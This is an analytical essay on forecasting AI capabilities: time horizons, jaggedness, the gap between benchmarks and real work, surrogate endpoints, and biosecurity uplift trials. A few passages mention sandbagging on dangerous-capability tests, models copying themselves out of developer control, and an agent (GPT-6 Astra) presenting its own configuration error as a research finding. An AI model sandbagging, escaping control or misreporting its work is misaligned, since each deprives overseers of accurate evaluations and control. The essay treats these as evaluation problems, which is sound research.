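Even a perfect forecast of a model's index score or time horizon would predict only an average. METR found fairly similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software, partly because the models perceived images poorly. A model with a one-hour horizon in software would then have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds at the screen.

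A 2025 result on a separate benchmark agrees with this. When the best software horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI reported that the leading system completed a little over 40% of the tasks in OSWorld, a set of simple jobs on a computer's screen. People took a median of about 112 seconds per task. A horizon of 90 seconds would produce roughly that success rate on tasks of this length.

On some other tasks, AI systems do better than their time horizons would predict. They could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Epoch AI also cites Tamay Besiroglu's calculation of the horizons the method would have given if researchers had used chess. Computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and today's would have horizons of decades. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but a long chess horizon would not have been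 a good reason in 1995 to expect a computer to manage a day of office work.

A safety team could respond by measuring many abilities separately and not combining the scores. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to do this in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). They call a model jagged if its strengths and weaknesses are distributed very differently from people's. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. The result is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the average person, or the average expert if experts are the comparison group.

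On the mathematics competition AIME 2025, people averaged 6.24 correct answers with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.20. Its result is therefore (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On a benchmark of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% and the model got 41%, which gives −1.02. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
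|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in about the bottom sixth of people at visual puzzles, although someone who knew only its average of 0.49 would expect it to be somewhat better than most. Gemini 3 Pro improved most where its predecessor was weakest, so its profile is more even. Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in this unevenness, or jaggedness, from one model to the next could be an early sign of a safety problem.

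For safety, the full profile is much more useful than the index. A model that was excellent at visual puzzles and poor at mathematics could have the same jaggedness, 1.50, as one that was excellent at breaking into computers and poor at writing letters. The method also caps results, for example at three standard deviations, to keep extreme values from dominating. A model slightly above the cap at hacking would then get the same result as one far above it. Some benchmarks have an even lower maximum. AIME has 15 questions, so a perfect score is worth only 2.50. Morris and colleagues use two tasks as an illustration and leave measuring full profiles to future research.

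### Abilities without a test

A profile can only include tasks that someone has thought of. Yudkowsky is talking about the other tasks when he says, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart. This is a little unfair to outsiders, who couldn't have predicted capabilities from losses that OpenAI kept private until November 2026. But OpenAI's own staff had the numbers, and Pachocki's essay matches losses with abilities only after the fact.

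杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities models showed at different scores. At about 0.99, models could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, they could reason effectively step by step in writing. New abilities in computer security and advanced mathematics appeared below 0.8, and at about 0.76 a model solved one long-standing open problem after another. The list gives no abilities for the range from 0.68 to 0.70.

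The list of losses and abilities is also less exact than it looks. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but OpenAI released its first reasoning models only in September 2024, and o1 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. So for a year and a half, models at that loss had a potential for reasoning that the public had not seen. Pachocki thinks reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that models already gained in pretraining. If he is right, people may notice an ability only after the loss has fallen below the level that made it possible, so the list will tend to place abilities too late.

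A forecaster also cannot assume that equal drops in loss bring equally large surprises. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the floor of the test text, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.30, but 38% if it is 0.60. The curve that forecast GPT-4's loss included a floor, but curves with quite different floors can fit past losses about equally well.

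Researchers can write tests for untested abilities. For example, if they write a test for copying a model out of its developer's control, and current models sometimes pass parts of it, they can extrapolate from those results with the methods that worked for HumanEval. This requires that someone has thought of the ability and that models already partly have it.

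## How far do higher scores carry over to real work?

A model that passes a programming test may still not do useful programming for an employer. Until recently, there was little data on this step from ability to use. In the autumn of 2026, several groups published figures on how often AI models finish tasks that people needed done. The models did much worse than their test scores suggested. When forecasting from a trend, however, it matters more whether this shortfall is growing than how large it is.

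### How tests differ from work

METR makes its tasks self-contained, so that a person or a model can start from the written instructions alone. An employee usually knows more than that, such as why the old code looks the way it does or what a manager rejected last month. According to METR's January note, most work lasting months also requires collaboration, but none of the group's tasks at the time included an exchange with a person. So if a model had a three-year horizon, we wouldn't know whether it could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's feedback along the way.

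Grading differs too, because a benchmark may involve thousands of runs and a program usually does the marking. For code, the program runs the new version and checks that the results are right, but not whether the code is readable or will cause trouble later. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a standard automated test of fixing real software. The maintainers would have rejected about half. At that rate, a model that passes 80% of the test would produce acceptable changes for only about 40% of the problems. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to respond to criticism, so the maintainers might have accepted more after a second attempt. In other work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm.

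Companies can also use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can grade. A program-graded test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities therefore needs more realistic tasks than the ones companies train on, and these are hard to build, according to the January note. The choice of tasks also makes progress look faster, because METR mostly writes tasks that models might be able to do within one or two years.

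Missing context and strict reviewers could lower models' success at real work by about the same factor each year. Training on gradable tasks is more worrying for a forecaster, because each new model could score much higher on the tests while improving little at everything else.

### METR's longer tasks

METR's old tasks had become too short for the best models. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on tasks that would take people far longer, and on some more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. At that rate, task length would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 hours in a little over six months,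 so the new figure roughly fits the older measurements.

Models did much worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

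A failure rate of 100% would mean less if METR's staff also turned down most of their colleagues' designs. But the result fits what we know about training. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticizes inflated claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

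Because no model has yet succeeded at the first task, there is no usable trend for predicting when models will design good evaluations.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents in the course of their work. Agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

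These figures come from real work, but the researchers chose which tasks to delegate. If they did the tasks they expected an agent to fail themselves, the success rate is higher than it would be for all their work. The mix of tasks can also change over time. Suppose researchers delegate only training-run checks and inference coding, and the checks grow from 20% to 40% of delegated tasks. At the rates above, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

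The rise from 23% to 46% could just as easily understate the improvement, because the tasks of two to four hours may have become harder between March and the autumn. In an earlier post from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks as well as succeeding more often.

In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement gives no success rate, so it could be true even if the system fails more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon. A system that succeeds at one three-day task in four can, in a sense, carry out three-day tasks. OpenAI also warned that research as a whole would probably not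 speed up as much as its measures of agents' work, because research has many other bottlenecks.

### Naam's comparison

Internal data like these can be compared directly with METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam (2026), does this for OpenAI and for Google, which has started to publish similar figures. Naam used a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the time horizon METR would find at 80% success, then compared it with the 80% horizon the company observed for the same model on its own tasks. The estimated horizon was 33 times the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

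Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 and 177, which compare the internal horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives the internal horizons themselves:

| Comparison at 80% success | Inferred from the index | Internal horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, same model | about 6.6 hours | about 12 minutes | 33 |
| Google, same model | about 6.2 hours | about 9 minutes | 41 |
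| Best models, against OpenAI | 26.7 hours | about 12 minutes | 133 |
| Best models, against Google | 26.7 hours | about 9 minutes | 177 |

The inferred hours in the first two rows assume the same internal horizons as the last two. The ratios of 133 and 177 combine the gap between tests and work with the gap between one company's models and the best available, so the ratios of 33 and 41 better measure how far test results carry over. Naam finds similarly large ratios, 111 and 114, for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research.

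One of the three objections Naam records from critics is that the index may not be the ideal measure. Converting an index score into hours adds error, and if 5 points still correspond to one doubling, a score that is 5 points too high doubles the inferred horizon. But METR's November result allows a check without the index. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, its 80% horizon should be about 8 hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. So the conversion doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. METR's human times could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even in the most favorable case, a 14-fold gap would remain.

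Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could explain part of the 133 and 177 figures, but not the ratios for the same model. Anthropic has published no comparable data, and Naam criticizes it for this.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or leave out information without which nobody could do them. Benchmark authors try to remove such tasks. A few of them barely affect a 50% horizon, but they have a large effect at 80%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours on tasks that can be done, and its odds of success halve whenever the length doubles:

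| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is only a quarter as long, which would reduce a gap of 33 to about 8. If 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% success on tasks of any length.

OpenAI's own figures suggest something like this is happening. If the 12 minutes and the 46% come from about the same period, fitting the kind of curve METR uses gives an internal 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours. That is more than ten times the internal 80% horizon, compared with about five times on METR's tasks. The agents therefore fail short tasks more often than their success on long ones would suggest. METR's 50% horizon of a work week is just under 20 times the internal one, and the gap at 80%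 is about twice as large.

The two kinds of horizon may also be based on different people's working times. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on problems in METR's own software. If OpenAI counts the time its own researchers would need, a task it puts at 12 minutes could take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. This difference alone would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

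Different hours and impossible tasks could therefore account for most or all of the ratio, even if METR measures the models' abilities correctly. But Naam is still right that a manager who reads that a model has an 80% horizon of 8 hours, and gives it a day of an experienced employee's work, will usually be disappointed.

### Finished work, judged by people

Researchers can also give models real assignments and have people judge the results. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the models against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee, where 100% means it could safely hand the task to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

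A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model saves 65% of the labor. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, and someone would have had to find the mistakes, some of which were hard to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusion.

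In November, Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's work on one task, analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie for first place on Epoch AI's index. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so companies can't easily solve the grading problem by having models grade each other.

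The two rounds show that a gain on the index doesn't always come with a gain at work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 5 points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra, yet both got 65% on the rubric. Claude's rubric score rose from 65% to 82% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Part of this difference could come from changes in the tasks or the grading, and the set of tasks is small.

The Remote Labor Index offers a larger sample, made up of real paid freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with the work of the professional who did the job, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out in 2025. By July 2026, less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital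 Labor Automation*, though it still fell short on about five projects in six. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Part of the rise came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step.

This benchmark probably understates how soon AI will matter economically, because a project counts as a failure even if the client could fix it in ten minutes. Epoch AI's test has the same bias. It used to include making a basic chart, but Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task and now partly automates the step in its daily work.

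### Whether people get faster

An employer can't work out how much time a model saves from a success rate or rubric score alone. Suppose a task takes a researcher two hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At a success rate of 23%, delegating takes 112 minutes on average, a saving of 6%. At 46%, it takes 85 minutes, a saving of 29%. But if checking takes an hour, delegating takes 125 minutes even at 46%, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. According to METR's January note, an estimate of research speed-up also needs data on the time people spend prompting and waiting.

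*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025 to measure how AI affected developers' working time. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Benchmark scores were rising quickly in those months, and the trial was the clearest early sign that higher scores didn't translate directly into faster work.

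The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models used are nearly two years old. METR started a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in early 2026. Developers from the first trial now seemed to take 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists this work under its attempts to measure the acceleration of AI research.

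In the follow-up, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back the tasks on which they thought it would help most. The estimates therefore probably understate the benefit, and this kind of trial gets harder to run as the tools become more useful. Developers' willingness to pay or wait for AI is not a good substitute for a trial, since those in the first trial were wrong about whether AI had helped them.

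### A constant gap or a growing one?

If the gap between tests and real work is a constant factor, the test trend is still useful, because performance on real work follows it after a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would succeed at OpenAI's real tasks of a given length about a year and a half after succeeding at METR's tasks of the same length. A safety team could plan around that delay even if it didn't know the cause.

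A growing gap would make the trend misleading. Suppose METR's horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months while horizons at work take twice as long to double. The gap would grow from a factor of 33 to about 105 after one year and 330 after two. Someone who planned with a fixed delay would expect real abilities far too early, and the error would grow every month.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This is the best evidence for a growing gap, and a finding by Nguyen and Fithian strengthens it. They found that METR's 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than its 2-minute tasks, so a 12-minute horizon should be easy to lengthen.

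But the 80% horizon is also the number most sensitive to what people delegate. In the earlier example, raising the share of impossible tasks from 10% to 15% halves the 80% horizon. If the model's underlying horizon doubled at the same time, the measured 80% horizon would not change. Researchers who come to trust their agents could easily hand over a few more badly specified or impossible tasks.

Success on OpenAI's longer tasks grew at about the rate expected from METR's trend. The rise from 23% to 46% is a 2.9-fold increase in the odds of success. The 50% horizon would have grown by the same factor with the slope used in the earlier example, or about sixfold with the shallower slope suggested by OpenAI's figures. METR's doubling time gives roughly a fourfold rise over seven months, which is between the two. The rapid rise on freelance projects also suggests that performance on real work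 can improve as fast as test scores, at least where a client can describe the result in advance.

For well-defined work that people can check, the better guess is that scores and real performance differ by a constant factor, so the trend is usable with a wide margin of error. Nobody has shown that the factor is constant for work that requires judgment or very high reliability, and companies' focus on gradable tasks is a reason to expect the gap there to grow. A forecaster could reasonably use METR's trend to estimate when agents will debug most training runs, but not when they will choose the research directions.

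OpenAI could test this by keeping a fixed sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March, removing the impossible ones, and giving the sample to every new model. Because the mix of tasks would stay the same, the company could see within a few months whether the 80% horizon really grows more slowly on real work than on METR's tests.

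## What would show that a score tracks danger?

An employer can check a model's work by looking at the result, but nobody can find out this way whether a model makes a biological attack more likely. Such attacks are very rare, researchers can't stage one, and a safety team needs the answer before anyone attempts one. The evidence therefore has to come from the steps that lead from a model's ability to the harm, and a capability score covers only the first.

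### What a score leaves out

A model contributes to an attack only if someone who wants to do harm gets hold of it and does better with it than they would with a search engine and other existing tools. Researchers call this improvement uplift. The model also has to help with an obstacle that currently stops attackers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum on how developers test for dangerous abilities, calls this a "bottleneck." If the bottleneck is a lack of laboratory skill, a model that only explains the theory changes little.

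The harm a model causes depends on its safeguards as well as its ability. Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into computers and have the same score. Each year, 100 criminals try one break-in with each model. They would succeed 2% of the time without a model's help and 6% of the time with it. One developer's filters stop 95 of the 100 from getting any help, while the other has released its model for download without working safeguards. The first model causes 0.2 extra break-ins a year and the second causes 4, a twentyfold difference that doesn't show up in the score.

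Uplift also depends on the user. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone attackers mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but they still lack expertise and have to do the physical work. Organized groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information. States may gain little relative to what they can already do, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms.

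Uplift is hard to summarize in one number. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it, which makes different tasks comparable. It gives a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect. But suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% and an expert team's from 20% to 30%. The novice's ratio is 5 and the team's is only 1.5, although the team's chance rose by 25 times as many percentage points. A study designed to detect a ratio of 5 could easily miss the team's improvement.

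Developers could lose control of a model without any malicious user being involved, so this danger depends on what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. Two models may be equally able to copy themselves to another computer, but perhaps only one would try without being told to. Capability tests measure how well a model does a task it has been told to do, so they can't distinguish the two. A bad tendency could even lower the score, because a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers call this sandbagging, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends checking for it before trusting a low result.

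A low score on a fair test is still useful, because a model that can't do any of the necessary steps won't give anyone much uplift. Companies relied on this reasoning in biology while models scored below experts on the benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, as one of the people behind a large laboratory trial points out in an essay for METR (2026). The benchmarks alone can no longer rule out the risk, and a high score doesn't show that the risk is real.

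### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take many years, so they often use a quicker measure, called a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure is a successful example. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but that trials had amply shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes. Makers of new blood pressure drugs therefore only had to show that their drugs lowered it.

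Irregular heartbeats looked like an equally good surrogate. People who had many extra beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether these drugs saved lives. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats. If they found one, they randomly assigned the patient to receive either that drug or a placebo.

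The full results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, came out in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of the safety of heart drugs, describes the trial as disappointing and hugely influential.

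In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice had set out what a surrogate must do to be trustworthy. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give the formal version, which comes down to three conditions:

- The surrogate predicts the real outcome.
- Once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received tells you nothing more about the outcome.
- A treatment that changes the surrogate also changes the outcome.

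Extra heartbeats met the first condition and failed the second. Two patients with equally regular heartbeats had different chances of survival if flecainide had regulated one patient's heartbeat, because the drug also affected the heart in other ways. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, which reviews methods for testing surrogates, calls the second condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

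When the conditions are applied to AI, a new model is the treatment, its score is the surrogate and harm is the outcome. A capability index may well meet the first condition, since more capable models can generally do more of what an attacker needs. It clearly fails the second, because two equally able models can do different amounts of harm if their safeguards differ. Pretraining loss fails even if the outcome is only ability, because models with almost equal losses, such as GPT-4o and o3, can differ widely in ability. The third condition fails whenever the bottleneck is something the model can't help with. Harm could even fall as scores rise if the company improves its safeguards faster than its models.

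The second condition is easier to meet for a narrower group of models. If a company compares only its own models, with the same safeguards and the same kinds of users, a capability score captures more of the differences between them. Similarly, doctors sometimes trust a surrogate for one class of drugs but not another.

Later statisticians replaced Prentice's yes-or-no test with a measure of how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are linked. They collect many trials and compare each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on patients. If the two effects are closely correlated, they can calculate what Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which doctors can conclude that patients will benefit. The equivalent for AI would be the smallest rise in a score from which a safety team could conclude that danger had increased.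 This is close to the number safety teams lack, but calculating it takes many trials with real outcomes.

### Harms that are too rare to count

If a mass-casualty biological attack would happen once in 50 years on average without AI, and AI doubles that rate, the chance of getting through five years without an attack falls from 90% to 82%. Five years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence either way. It would take 75 years without an attack to reject the doubled rate at the usual 5% level. For a harm that has never happened, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, researchers don't even have a starting rate.

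*Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* advises researchers who adopt a surrogate to keep counting deaths from the cancer as well. AI researchers can't do the same with catastrophic attacks. They can only measure an outcome between the score and an attack, such as whether novices with a model get further in a safe imitation of the dangerous task. A trial can test whether a higher score means more success at the imitation, but whether that success means more attacks remains a matter of judgment.

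Computer crime is common enough for a more direct test. Criminals already use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and national agencies collect reports of computer break-ins. If a score tracks danger, break-ins should become more common some time after attackers get models with higher scores.

However, the number of break-ins also depends on defenders. Suppose better models raise attackers' success rate against unrepaired systems from 3% to 4.5%, while defenders use the same models to repair a third of those systems completely. The overall success rate stays at 3%, although anyone who hasn't made the repairs is in more danger than before. The number of reported break-ins could also rise for reasons unrelated to models, such as a new law requiring companies to report more incidents.

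An agency could avoid some of this by running decoy servers with the same unpatched software every year and recording how long each one lasts before someone breaks in. The defense would then stay constant. The agency would still have to compare the results with the scores of the models that attackers use. If those are mostly free models that anyone can download, the industry's highest score is the wrong one to compare.

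### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the best evidence comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

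The models had done very well on benchmarks. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But only 4 of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%).

Experts had not expected this. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report forecasts from this survey of a 27% success rate with models and 12% without, or 2.25 times as many successes with models.

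Another study used models from the same generation, including o3, but no laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology questions and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The results of the two studies look very different:

| Outcome | Performance with models, relative to without | 95% interval |
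|---|---|---|
| Three core laboratory tasks, forecast | 2.25 times | |
| Three core laboratory tasks, result | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| A typical laboratory task, estimated from all five tasks | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Written and computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of studies. Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, some of whom alternated between working with and without models. The exact ratios therefore shouldn't carry much weight. But someone who knew only the models' scores couldn't have told whether to expect a result like the one in the second row or the one in the last.

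One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another explanation is that novices don't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often did better alone than the novices using them. Uplift could therefore grow without better models, as people learn to use the ones they have.

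A reanalysis from November 2026 supports a third explanation, that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at one of the core tasks, which starts with a planning step on the computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having passed this step, of whom only 12 went on to complete the task, so manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 of them had a workable plan in their final attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore as high as 41%, not 21%. If all 56 had had one and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been 23 successes, almost twice as many. (This is probably too optimistic, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory.)

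Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. This matters for interpreting a trend because better models remove the obstacle of bad advice, but may not make up for a lack of manual skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory. A repeat of the trial with current models would probably find more uplift, but how much more is unknown. The best models now score far above o3 on Epoch AI's index, and a single trial with models of o3's generation can't show how uplift changes as scores rise.

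### One model, four kinds of weapon

Uplift can also differ between fields for the same model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an unreleased model with 527 participants, most of whom had taken a little college science. Participants wrote plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, either with the model or with internet search alone. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

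An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the radiological plans met this standard, even though the experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level about equally often for chemical plans (69%) and radiological plans (68%).

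The model's single index score can't explain why uplift appeared in one field but not in the other three. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that general benchmarks alone can't predict such differences. After the developer changed the model's training and filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a new test. Such changes can remove most of a danger while barely affecting a general capability score.

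The study has limits. The participants only wrote plans, the paper doesn't describe their assignment to groups as random, and the strict definition could have left smaller real effects uncounted.

### The cost of measuring people

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to become a standard part of safety testing, because a test of the model alone can't show what a person will manage to do with it. The main objection is that these studies take too long. According to METR's essay, the Active Site trial took four people over a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session.

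Money is less of a problem. The trial cost $1.9 million, and two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million, according to the essay. Experienced staff are harder to find. Teams of experts may gain the most dangerous abilities, but they are the most difficult to study because they are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when they are trying to do something new.

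Even a well-run trial gives a narrow result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. The studies had a median of 110 participants. The interviewees described models that changed during a study, users who became more skilled, and a comparison group that was hard to keep away from AI. Three of the 16 studies discussed will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons.

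Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect, which guards against false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger, so they recommend a level of 0.05 and enough participants to detect a worrying effect 95% of the time. Their standard is better for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The Active Site trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, because so few people in either group completed them. A company that treated "no significant difference" in such a trial as proof of safety would miss a real doubling about two times in three.

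The problem is worse in the small studies that companies can finish before a release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than another model, Kimi K3, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant. Comparing each new model with an existing one can also miss gradual increases. If every release provides 10% more uplift than the one before, a small trial will probably never detect the difference, but uplift will nearly double in seven releases.

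### Connecting trials to scores

METR's essay proposes a compromise in which researchers run a large trial about twice a year and use it to check the benchmarks that companies rely on between trials. If a trial finds more danger than expected, the company tightens its safeguards. This works only if the company can still change how people use the model, so it doesn't help with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

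Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula for the months between trials:

uplift = β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + … + βₙ × benchmarkₙ

Researchers would estimate the β values from past trials and then predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. The prediction would be a surrogate for measured uplift, like the surrogate endpoints used in medical trials, and would need as much data as they do. With five benchmarks and five trials of one model each, the formula will generally fit the past results perfectly even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift. At two trials a year, five trials would take more than two years, and the newest model would usually score higher than any model in the data.

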